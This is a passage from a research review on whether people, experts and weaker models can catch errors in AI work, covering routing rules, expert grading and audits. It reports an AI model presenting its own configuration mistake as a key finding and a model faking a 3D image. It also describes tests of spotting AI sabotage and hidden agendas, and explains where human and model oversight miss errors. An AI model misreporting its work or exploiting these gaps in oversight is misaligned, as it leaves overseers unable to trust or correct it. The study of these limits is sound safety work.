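On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. So the AI usually helped the people, but an organisation that cared only about the measured results would have done better, on average, to use only the stronger of the two.

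When people outperformed the AI, people and AI working together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was stronger, they did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

### Fake reviews and woodpeckers

One set of experiments in the analysis includes a case of each kind. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave each of 225 crowd workers one of three 30-item tasks. The AI was simulated and got 22 of the 30 items right (73%), although the researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only 3 of 10 items from two types that it handled badly. One group of participants worked alone, a second saw the AI's answers, and a third saw the answers along with a warning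 on those 10 items, for example that the AI was only 20% accurate for items of that type.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who outperform the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. Malone makes the same point in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. This hypothesis might explain why the results differ, but the experiments did not test it directly.

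The details give it some support. The differences that Cabrera and colleagues report suggest that both joint figures in the table come from the group that saw warnings. People who saw the AI's answers without warnings did worse at telling two similar woodpeckers apart than people working alone. Adding warnings improved their performance. They had the skill to correct the AI, but many used that skill only when told that the AI was weak on these birds.

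On the fake reviews, the warnings made no significant difference to accuracy on the difficult items. People knew that the AI was probably wrong but had little ability to judge the reviews themselves. They could still have used the warnings, because each review was either genuine or fake. Participants did not follow this strategy, but someone who accepted the AI's answers on ordinary reviews and reversed them on the difficult ones would have got 26 out of 30 right (87%), more than the AI did, without any skill at spotting fakes.

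The third task, classifying satellite images, shows that help can make little difference when people are already good at a task. People got about 90% right on their own and noticed many of the AI's errors without a warning. Neither the AI nor the warnings significantly changed their overall accuracy.

### Why joint accuracy is indirect evidence

The meta-analysis fits the everyday rule, but it measured only joint accuracy, which can show a gain with one AI and a loss with another even when people's ability to check the output is the same.

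Suppose an overseer working alone gets 65% of yes/no questions right. When shown an AI's answers, the overseer catches 50% of the AI's errors and accepts 90% of its right answers. The table shows the results for 100 questions.

| | Weak AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers from the AI alone | 60 | 90 |
| Right AI answers the overseer accepts | 54 | 81 |
| AI errors the overseer corrects | 20 | 5 |
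| Right answers together | 74 | 86 |
| Best score alone | 65 (person) | 90 (AI) |
| Difference | +9 | −4 |

The overseer is equally good at checking both systems. But the strong AI makes only 10 errors the person could correct and gives 90 right answers they could wrongly change, so the person makes the results worse overall. A weaker partner therefore has less to add, even if they judge individual answers no worse.

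If people chose at random whenever they disagreed with the AI, the joint score would fall between the two separate scores. Arithmetic alone therefore can't explain the gains on tasks where people were stronger, which show that people could tell, to some extent, which answers to change. They may have had this ability on the other tasks too, despite the losses there.

The age of the experiments is another limit, since most of them tested systems much weaker than today's. The results also varied widely. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

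### People and a language model on eight kinds of question

A newer experiment gave people and an AI model the same questions and shows which ones each got wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions from nine sources. Over 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, answered them. The participants were crowd workers experienced in evaluating AI, not specialists in the subjects. They could search the web and use AI tools, but not rely on AI alone.

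For each question, the researchers took the majority answer from three people and the model's most common answer from 20 attempts. They dropped one source of factual questions because the model got 98% of them right, and set aside two fifths of the rest for tuning. On the remaining 952 questions, people got 49.9% right and the model got 68.9%.

The last column of the table, calculated from Xu and colleagues' results, shows how many of the model's errors were on questions that people got right when they answered alone.

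| Task (source) | People | AI | AI errors that people got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions requiring a search (FACTS Search) | 69% | 87% | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 61% | 81% | 16 of 35 (46%) |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44% | 68% | 9 of 28 (32%) |
| Varied reasoning problems (BIG-Bench) | 30% | 62% | 16 of 89 (18%) |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 13% | 19% | 5 of 71 (7%) |
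| Spotting an AI tutor's hidden aim (Hidden Agenda) | 83% | 82% | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Spotting an AI that promotes false answers (Web of Lies) | 73% | 82% | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Spotting sabotage by an AI agent (SHADE-Arena) | 42% | 58% | 14 of 27 (52%) |
| All | 50% | 69% | 85 of 296 (29%) |

On the knowledge and reasoning tasks in the first five rows, people could correct a larger share of the model's errors on the tasks they did better, as the everyday rule predicts. However, the figures are based on answers people gave on their own, and they might have changed those answers after seeing the model's.

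People got half of all the questions right, but only 29% of those the model got wrong. People were right and the model was wrong on 85 questions, or 8.9% of the total, which is the most that choosing between the two answers could add to the model's accuracy.

The last three tasks measure oversight more directly. Participants read a record of an AI assistant's behaviour and said whether the behaviour was suspicious. In one record from Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor steers a conversation about gardening towards a malicious link. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent carries out an ordinary job, such as managing payments, and sometimes also a secret harmful one.

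Xu and colleagues consider deception detection especially promising for combining people and AI, because it supplied 28 of the 85 questions that only people got right. But these were yes/no questions, so random guessing would also be right on about half of the model's 49 errors on the three tasks. That is 24 or 25 questions, only slightly fewer than the 28 people got right.

The SHADE-Arena result is even weaker. People corrected 14 of the model's 27 errors, about what random guessing would achieve, and their overall accuracy was 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In the full set, 71 of the 106 records contained sabotage, so calling every record suspicious would have been 67% accurate, better than either the people or the model.

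People and the model may still differ in what they notice. In Hidden Agenda, the cases that only people caught involved social manipulation, such as coaxing a user into finding a researcher's email address. Those that only the model caught involved technical threats, such as links disguised as educational resources. If this difference held up in a larger sample, it would help decide which conversations people should read. So far it is based on a few cases that the researchers examined after seeing the results.

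### Why confidence chose the wrong questions

A common way to divide work between people and AI is to accept the AI's answer when its confidence is high and ask a person when it is low. Xu and colleagues tried several versions of this rule. They first adjusted the model's stated confidence to match how often it was right, then chose thresholds using the questions they had set aside.

The best rules got 69.3% right, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The difference is about four questions out of 952, which could easily be chance. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have reached 77.8%.

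The model's average confidence in each group of questions explains the poor result.

| Who was right | Questions | Model's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 81% |
| Only the model | 266 | 77% |
| Only people | 85 | 65% |
| Neither | 211 | 52% |

The model was least confident on questions that neither it nor people got right. A low confidence threshold therefore sends people mainly questions where asking them doesn't help. A higher threshold would send them more of the questions that only people could answer, but also many that only the model could. The rule examined in detail sent people just 9 of the 85 questions where they would have corrected the model. Even the best threshold, chosen in hindsight, would have produced a gain of only 0.6 points.

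Better calibration would not solve this. A model that is right 69% of the time and always reports 69% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help decide which answers to check. Routing depends on discrimination, which means higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

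### Showing people the model's best guesses

Xu and colleagues also tested whether AI help could improve people's answers on questions where the model was unsure. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own answer. On 122 test questions, the average accuracy of individual participants rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

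Most of the gain came from questions the model answered correctly. On those 46 questions, people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 the model got wrong, it rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. People adopted the AI's suggestions 77% of the time when the model was right, but also 61% of the time when it was wrong.

In a second method, the model split each question into smaller ones, and people helped with the parts where it was unsure. This seemed to help with factual questions that require several searches, but it failed on all 17 deception questions. In the gardening tutor case, the model produced ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and ground cover. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so answering all ten correctly would not have revealed the deception.

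Xu and colleagues conclude from these results that people's accuracy is less of a bottleneck than knowing when to ask people and helping them notice the model's mistakes. The routing results partly support this, because people already had the right answer to 85 questions that the model got wrong, and the routing rule used hardly any of those answers.

But people's accuracy also limits what better routing can achieve. Even a perfect rule would have left 211 wrong answers, because neither the people nor the AI got those questions right. Some of the 85 right answers were also lucky guesses, which no rule could identify in advance, so the practical limit for these participants is below 77.8%. Specialists might have raised it by answering some of the 211 questions, particularly in science, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the results could be very different with experts.

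### A test where people and AI were about equally accurate

People might correct the AI more effectively if they were as good at the task. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) examined this situation in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using newer models and 3,957 questions related to AI safety. Committees of three people got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%. They deliberately chose question sets that the models found difficult, so the similar scores don't mean that people match these models in general.

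People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, compared with 8.9% in the earlier study. But people became worse at correcting Sonnet when they saw three possible answers from it, in random order and without being told how confident it was. On questions Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On questions it got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points. The two changes nearly cancelled out, leaving their overall accuracy at 61.7%.

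Offering alternatives did not prevent this. On a set of questions about whether a model was lying, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, only 11% of the responses that picked from the list picked the right answer. Having Google's Gemini split up the question, a different kind of help, also reduced people's accuracy on the AI's errors, from 36.2% to 21.8%.

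The earlier study found no such fall, perhaps because it showed suggestions only on questions where the model was unsure. Among those questions, people working without help correctly answered only 19% of the ones the model got wrong, so they had few right answers to abandon. Shi and colleagues also warn that their comparison doesn't show that the help caused the change, and on some questions the assistant lacked the web search that the tested model had. Both studies still found that AI suggestions helped people more when the AI was right.

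### Questioning the model and searching the web

More time and better sources might help people who can't judge an answer at a glance. Recchia and colleagues tested this in two experiments on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers made sure the AI answered exactly three quarters of the questions correctly. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

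In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions before and after talking to GPT-3.5. They could question the model freely but could not use outside sources. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, a simple method related to debate between AIs.

People answered 55% of the questions correctly before the conversation and 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answer. Each person faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 people ended up with the right answer to it, a catch rate of 38%. The overall score implies that they accepted about 82% of the model's right answers.

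Even that catch rate overstates how well people detected errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, about a fifth of all the errors, people who could barely do the task alone drew out contradictions or worked out the answer from the model's responses. Recchia and colleagues expect this method to work less well on models that are wrong but consistent, or that deceive people skilfully.

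Reading arguments for both sides did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy, but it made them less inclined to move towards the model's answer. In an additional analysis, they were also more accurate when the model was wrong. The study had not planned this test, so the result needs repeating.

The second experiment gave people better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They could use any website but no AI chatbot. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look up to check its answer.

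People who received the list did no better than those who did not. They got 73% right, compared with 74%, and the difference was not significant. In the first wave, people with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The gap disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers changed the instructions and paid a $15 bonus for each right answer. Specialists judged only about 40% of the listed questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so a better list might have worked.

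Both groups scored about as well as they would have by accepting everything GPT-4 told them. Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, a participant may check three true statements in an argument and come to trust its false conclusion.

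Ten other people did the same research without seeing the AI's answers and got 73% right on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Scores in the main groups varied much less, as they would if seeing the AI's answers moved both strong and weak participants' scores towards the AI's accuracy. But ten people are too few to establish this, and they were not randomly assigned along with the others. People may also have found misleading information online about the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, whether or not they had seen its answer.

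Recchia and colleagues list further limits. They tested only simple forms of help on questions with two answer options, and participants may have varied in how hard they tried. The topics may have been too specialised for a non-expert to master in 20 minutes.

In Anthropic's 2022 study of scalable oversight, people who talked to a language model did better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and cast doubt on this hopeful result. They found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations were less likely to be right. Many participants may have succeeded by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't, so its benefit should shrink as models improve.

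### Deciding which items to send to a person

If the aim is to get the most right answers, an item should go to a person when that person is more likely than the AI to get it right. Low AI confidence is not enough reason to do this, because the person may find the item even harder. In Xu and colleagues' study, individuals without help got 28% of the low-confidence test questions right and the model got 38%, so sending all of these questions to people would have lowered accuracy.

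An invented example shows how one rule for routing items to people can lower accuracy while another raises it. An AI handles 1,000 items and gets 900 right. The first rule sends people the 200 items on which the AI is least confident. The AI would get 140 of these right and people get 120, so the total falls to 880. The second rule sends people 100 items of a kind they know well. The AI would get 75 of these right and people get 90, so the total rises to 915.

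People received 60 of the AI's 100 errors under the first rule and only 25 under the second. A manager who judged the rules by these counts would choose the wrong one. The first rule might still be useful if people only had to flag doubtful items for a further check, because a mistaken flag would then waste time instead of replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

To find out which kinds of item people handle better than the AI, an organisation can have people answer a random sample without seeing the AI's output. It then needs to establish the correct answers and compare people's accuracy with the AI's on each kind. If people get 85% of one kind right, the AI gets 75%, and their errors are unrelated, the organisation would need about 250 items of that kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should then test any rule it draws from the results on new items, because differences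 that stood out in the first sample will tend to be smaller in the next (regression to the mean).

The sample must include items on which the AI was confident, because otherwise nobody will discover the confident errors that the rule never sends to people. In Xu and colleagues' study, 76 of the 85 questions that only people got right stayed with the model, and its average confidence on them was 70%. If an audit keeps finding errors that people could have corrected, the rule is sending people the wrong items.

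A rule can also fail on the items it sends to people. The clearest sign is that people change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. If they almost never change an answer, the AI may be right on those items, or people may be deferring to it. Having people answer some items before they see the AI's output would help distinguish between these explanations.

A good rule for routing questions between people and the AI may be hard to find. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the human or the AI alone. Some combinations produced gains, but no method did so consistently. A rule based on the question's content found more cases where people could correct the AI than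 a rule based on how consistently the model answered, but it also replaced more of the AI's right answers.

The information people see with an item may matter as much as which items they receive. Shi and colleagues cite earlier fact-checking research in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence without its verdict. They recommend testing this approach on wrong answers that the AI rated with high confidence, which a rule based on confidence would never send to a person.

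## Asking experts to judge AI work in their own field

Most participants in these experiments judged subjects they did not work in. If being able to do a task makes people better at overseeing it, oversight should work best when the overseer does the same work for a living. Even then, an expert's check is of limited use if a second expert would disagree, or if it costs too much to use on more than a few outputs.

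### Grading AI by the standard for employees

In October 2026, Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, tested whether six models could do its staff's jobs. It gave them 11 tasks drawn from its work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back all of their outputs if an employee had submitted them.

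Some of the flaws were obvious. Fable 5.1 crammed so much into one chart that nothing in it was clear. Others took more knowledge to spot. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, and someone who read only the conclusions could easily have believed it.

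An expert who finds such faults may not save any time. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an earlier test in which a researcher thought an article by Claude Opus 4.5 looked fine on the surface. But it had so many problems of style and accuracy that the researcher would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

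The grades also ranked models differently from benchmarks. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index, ahead of Fable 5.1, but Epoch's staff gave the two models the same grade. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and that models do worse on open-ended work. However, part of the 17-point gap could come from the choice of tasks or the graders' tastes, because there were so few tasks.

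These grades measure only the models' performance. Epoch's own staff supplied the ground truth, so nobody can tell from the scores how many faults the staff missed.

### Researchers grading attempts at their own question

Few people are better qualified to oversee AI work on a problem than someone who has just spent months on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers graded the agents' papers as if they were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

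The paper that scored 1 was about an alarm to warn when a certain type of prediction model became less accurate on new data. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, called this "proof by example". A careful outsider might have noticed that leap, but would have been less likely to see that the agent's alternative method was either identical to one already published by other researchers or part of another. Nguyen also noticed that the main text and an appendix described the method differently.

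The other paper tested whether changes to a language model's internal weights could control its personality. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, then measured the trait by counting words associated with it. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute objected that this was potentially circular. The agent had also tried and failed to produce harmful behaviours. Africa knew that these are hard to produce at all, so the agent's small training datasets were probably a large part of the reason. Africa's specialist knowledge also worked in the paper's favour, because Africa recognised one result as new and surprising.

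AI reviewers had flagged many of the same faults while the agents were still working, but they listed the fatal ones among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The agents' own review process mostly returned "Weak Reject", and an outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. The human experts largely added a sense of which faults mattered most, along with knowledge of earlier work.

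The reviewers rejected both bad papers, which is consistent with a high catch rate but doesn't show how often they would accept a good paper, because there was none to accept. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa commented in a side note that the agent's paper missed the point of the paper Africa had co-written. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these possible biases. They also acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They have published the reviews so that others can judge them.

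### Planted errors in ratings of teaching videos

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both rates by tampering with an AI that rates teaching videos. They recruited 12 people with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan, who scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first worked alone. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores.

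The researchers planted errors by changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors. An expert who gave an agreement rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as having caught the error. The catch rate on the 26 valid planted errors was 44%. It was 51% for scores that were too generous and 40% for those that were too harsh. Experts also objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores.

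At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, experts would miss 28 of them, and 95 of their 117 objections would be mistaken. Real errors could be harder to catch than the planted ones, because the researchers dropped planted errors that experts could not verify from the video. But a neutral rating of 3 counted as a miss, so the 44% leaves out some cases in which experts had doubts.

Experts revised their own scores in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, and in 17% of those where the AI was right. They often recognised a bad AI score and left their own alone. Keeping their score is usually right, since they have no reason to move towards a suggestion they know is wrong. But an organisation that stores only the final scores won't learn that the expert distrusted the AI. Dong and colleagues suggest treating such disagreement as a signal for further review.

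The AI also caught an error that all 12 experts had missed when working alone. The narrator of a biology video said that DNA is copied during the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but it is copied before the division starts. One expert said they didn't know enough biology to judge. The experts were experienced teachers, but checking this claim took a biologist, so "expert" has to mean someone with expertise in the subject being checked.

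### What disagreement between experts implies

Before seeing the AI's scores, the 12 experts often disagreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.38.

Conference reviewing has a similar problem. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. The two figures are consistent if each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the observed agreement of about 75% is only about 12 percentage points above chance.

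If every paper has a right verdict, one of the two committees must be wrong whenever they disagree. When they disagree on a quarter of the papers, at least one in eight of their verdicts is wrong, so their average accuracy can't exceed 87.5%.

The same reasoning limits the catch rate. If two graders disagree on a share *d* of the wrong outputs, one of them misses the error each time, so their average catch rate is at most 1 − *d*/2. Suppose 40 of 100 outputs are wrong and the graders disagree on 25. If the disagreements are spread evenly, 10 of them concern wrong outputs, and the maximum catch rate is 87.5%. If all 25 concern wrong outputs, the maximum is 69%. The disagreement rate doesn't give a minimum, because graders can agree and all be wrong, as the 12 experts were about meiosis.

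The ceiling may also be far above what experts achieve. On a typical item in the video study, the experts' own scores had a standard deviation of about one point. Suppose an imaginary expert's opinion varies around the right score by that much, and the expert objects whenever the AI's score is more than 1.645 points from that opinion. This expert would object to 10% of correct scores, as the real experts did. The table compares how many planted errors the imaginary expert and the real experts would catch.

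| Size of the planted error | Imaginary expert | Real experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 64% | 29% |
| 3 points | 91% | 41% |
| 4 points | 99% | 55% |

The comparison is rough, partly because the study counted an AI score as correct if it was within a point of the right one. Allowing for that would lower the numbers in the first column somewhat, but a large gap would remain, so differences of opinion probably explain only part of the misses. The AI's score and its reasons may have swayed the experts, as wrong suggestions swayed the radiologists reading mammograms.

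After the experts had seen the AI's scores, alpha rose from 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that the AI helped the experts judge more consistently, but people who all move towards the same advice will agree more whether or not the advice is good. An organisation that wants to know how much its experts agree should measure this before they see the AI's assessment.

### When there are too many outputs to check

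Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, partly because grading each one took days. At two working days per paper, grading 1,000 papers would take one expert about nine years. RAND describes costly human grading as a frequent bottleneck in evaluating open-ended AI work.

One response is to automate the grading. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI compared work by AI models with work by industry professionals, and released 220 of the tasks along with an automated grader. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, this grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other, and OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for them. That small gap is reassuring only if the experts often agree. The Center also describes a case in which GPT-5.5 faked a 3D image. Catching the fake meant opening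 the project file and inspecting the shapes. An automated judge that can't reliably operate the software won't do this. Hong found that models used as judges preferred their own output to better work by people.

Experts could instead check a random sample. This can show how common errors are if someone has measured how accurately the experts check, but it doesn't catch errors in the unchecked outputs. With the rates from the video study, experts would reject 11.7% of outputs if 5% were wrong, and 10% if none were. A manager who took the rejection rate as the error rate would conclude that a system with no errors was wrong 10% of the time. It would also take thousands of checks to tell these two cases apart.

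### Auditing whether people still understand the work

AI developers face this problem in their own research. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before any single output is too hard for an expert to understand. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and they quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, code output had grown while human reviewers were making fewer comments per line. Fewer comments are an imperfect sign of neglect, because a reviewer can read code carefully and have nothing to add.

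One proposal is to test the people responsible for the work instead of the output. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the team behind it, much as in a thesis defence. The team would have to answer without help from AI. They would need to thoroughly understand the design, the process and how the code behaves, and know the main findings well. No single person would have to know everything, and nobody would have to explain a model's behaviour more deeply than the field can.

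If the team failed, it would have to stop developing that work, and any release that depended on it, until it had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit responsible would lose its authorisation to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases.

The proposal relies on a version of the everyday rule that people can't check what they don't understand. That seems reasonable for a complicated experiment, but understanding may not be enough. Someone who can explain a design perfectly may still have missed a bug in it. A team could also have an AI explain the work just before the audit and unknowingly repeat its mistakes. Bodkin and colleagues also expect accountability to help, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

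A developer could test whether audit results predict good checking by planting errors in work that teams are about to review. If the teams that do well in audits also catch more of the errors, the audits measure something useful for oversight. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a related idea from Chan and colleagues, in which an organisation directs an AI to sabotage the organisation's research and checks whether its usual oversight detects the sabotage.

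### Running an expert evaluation

An organisation can measure how well its experts check AI work before relying on them. It should write down what counts as acceptable before anyone sees an output, including which faults would by themselves make the work unacceptable. A simple count of faults would give a circular measurement the same weight as a crowded chart. For qualities that are partly a matter of taste, experts may disagree because they want different things, and a catch rate means little until they agree on a standard. Where possible, someone other than the graders should establish the ground truth, for example by rerunning an experiment or tracing a claim to its source.

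The graders should receive AI and human work mixed together and unlabelled, with enough good work to measure how often they accept it. For research like that in Kirgis and colleagues' study, a human researcher could attempt the same question as the AI with the same time and budget, and a specialist who had not worked on that question could grade both attempts. Graders may still recognise an AI's style, so it helps to ask them afterwards which pieces they thought were AI-written.

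Some of the work should contain planted errors, from glaring to subtle, as in the test for hospital departments. A test with only 26 planted errors, like the one in the video study, can measure how well a group of experts catches errors, but it provides little information about any one expert.

Two people should grade each item separately before they discuss it, so that the organisation can see how far they agree and choose how to combine their verdicts. If each person caught errors and rejected correct outputs at the rates found in the video study, and their mistakes were independent, rejecting an output when either objected would catch 69% of errors but also reject 19% of correct outputs. Requiring both to object would catch only 19% of errors and reject 1% of correct outputs. But people with similar training tend to miss the same things, so a biologist and a teacher would make a better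 pair for a biology video than two teachers.

Graders should also record how long each item takes. If they will have ten minutes per item in normal work, a catch rate measured with two hours per item will probably be too high, so they should repeat the test at the normal pace. They can also use the times to calculate how many hours it takes to find an error. If 5% of outputs are wrong, experts catch 44% of the errors, and each check takes an hour, then 1,000 hours of work will catch 22 errors, or about one every 45 hours. Whether the checking is worth that much time depends on how much harm one error would do.

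## Widening the gap: weaker overseers judging stronger models

To study how oversight changes as AI systems get further ahead of the people who check them, researchers would need overseers at many levels of skill, each judging AI systems of many strengths. Collecting that many expert judgements would be too slow and expensive, so researchers often use a weak language model in place of the human overseer and a stronger one in place of the AI that people will have to supervise. They can measure a model's ability to do a task almost exactly by repeating each question, and vary that ability by picking a larger or smaller model. Verdicts from models are also cheap to collect. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models.

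A weak model differs from a person in more than knowledge, though. It doesn't get bored with repetitive work, and it has no patients or career at stake. It has usually learned from much the same text as the stronger model, so the two may share mistakes that a person would not make. People and models may also respond differently to help. Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate between two AI systems made people more accurate but had mixed effects on models. Experiments that use weak models in place of people can show what makes checking easier or harder, but their exact percentages may not carry over to people.

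### Harder problems and stronger solvers

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions. The 12 test sets contained 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 problems that require reasoning about short texts or science. Fourteen of the models were open, with 2 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it on average.

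Harder problems mainly lowered the acceptance rate, while the catch rate showed no clear trend. In their written reasoning, the checkers tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the one they were judging. Their own solutions were more often wrong on hard problems, which may explain the result. A mistake in the checker's own solution appeared in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. The redo-and-compare model predicts this pattern.

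Stronger solvers mainly lowered the catch rate. It fell for nearly all the checkers and in all three subjects, as it did from 68% to 17% for the checker Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers compared solvers only on problems that every one of them had got wrong at least once, so differences between the problems can't explain the fall. Acceptance rates were mostly above 70% and rose towards 100% as the solvers improved, so a checker faced with a strong solver approved nearly everything. Suppose the solver gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the checker accepts 97% of those but catches only 17% of the errors. Of the 956 answers it accepts, 83 would be wrong, or 8.7%, compared with 10% without any check.

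Across all the problems, models' checking ability rose almost linearly with their solving ability. Separating the problems by difficulty changed this relationship.

| Problems | Share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the 15 models | How checking changed as the checker's solving ability rose |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | In mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%; in the other subjects it stayed flat |
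| Medium | 40–50% | It rose in an almost straight line (correlation above 0.9) |
| Easy | 80–90% | It rose steadily, then steeply once the checker could solve about 90% of the problems itself |

The everyday rule therefore fit medium problems well but hard ones poorly, and on hard reasoning problems, checkers did worse than random guessing. "Hard" means hard for these 15 models. Many newer models can solve such problems more often and might also check them better, but they would face new problems near the limit of their own ability.

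These patterns affect how much a developer gains from a better checker. On mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, the small model Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 percentage points lower than the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered out the answers it judged wrong, the gap was only 2.5 points, because the small model's errors were easier to spot. But when the solver was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, neither GPT-4o nor the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B helped much as a filter, and GPT-4o was little better than Qwen2.5-7B.

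### Judges that cannot answer the question

A checker's average ability may matter less than whether it can answer the particular question. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this with 160 questions written by finance professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. Six models answered every question, and three human annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers. Five of the models then acted as judges.

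The table shows how well GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators when choosing the correct answer from two. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A reference is an answer that the judge can compare the two against.

| | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
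| Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

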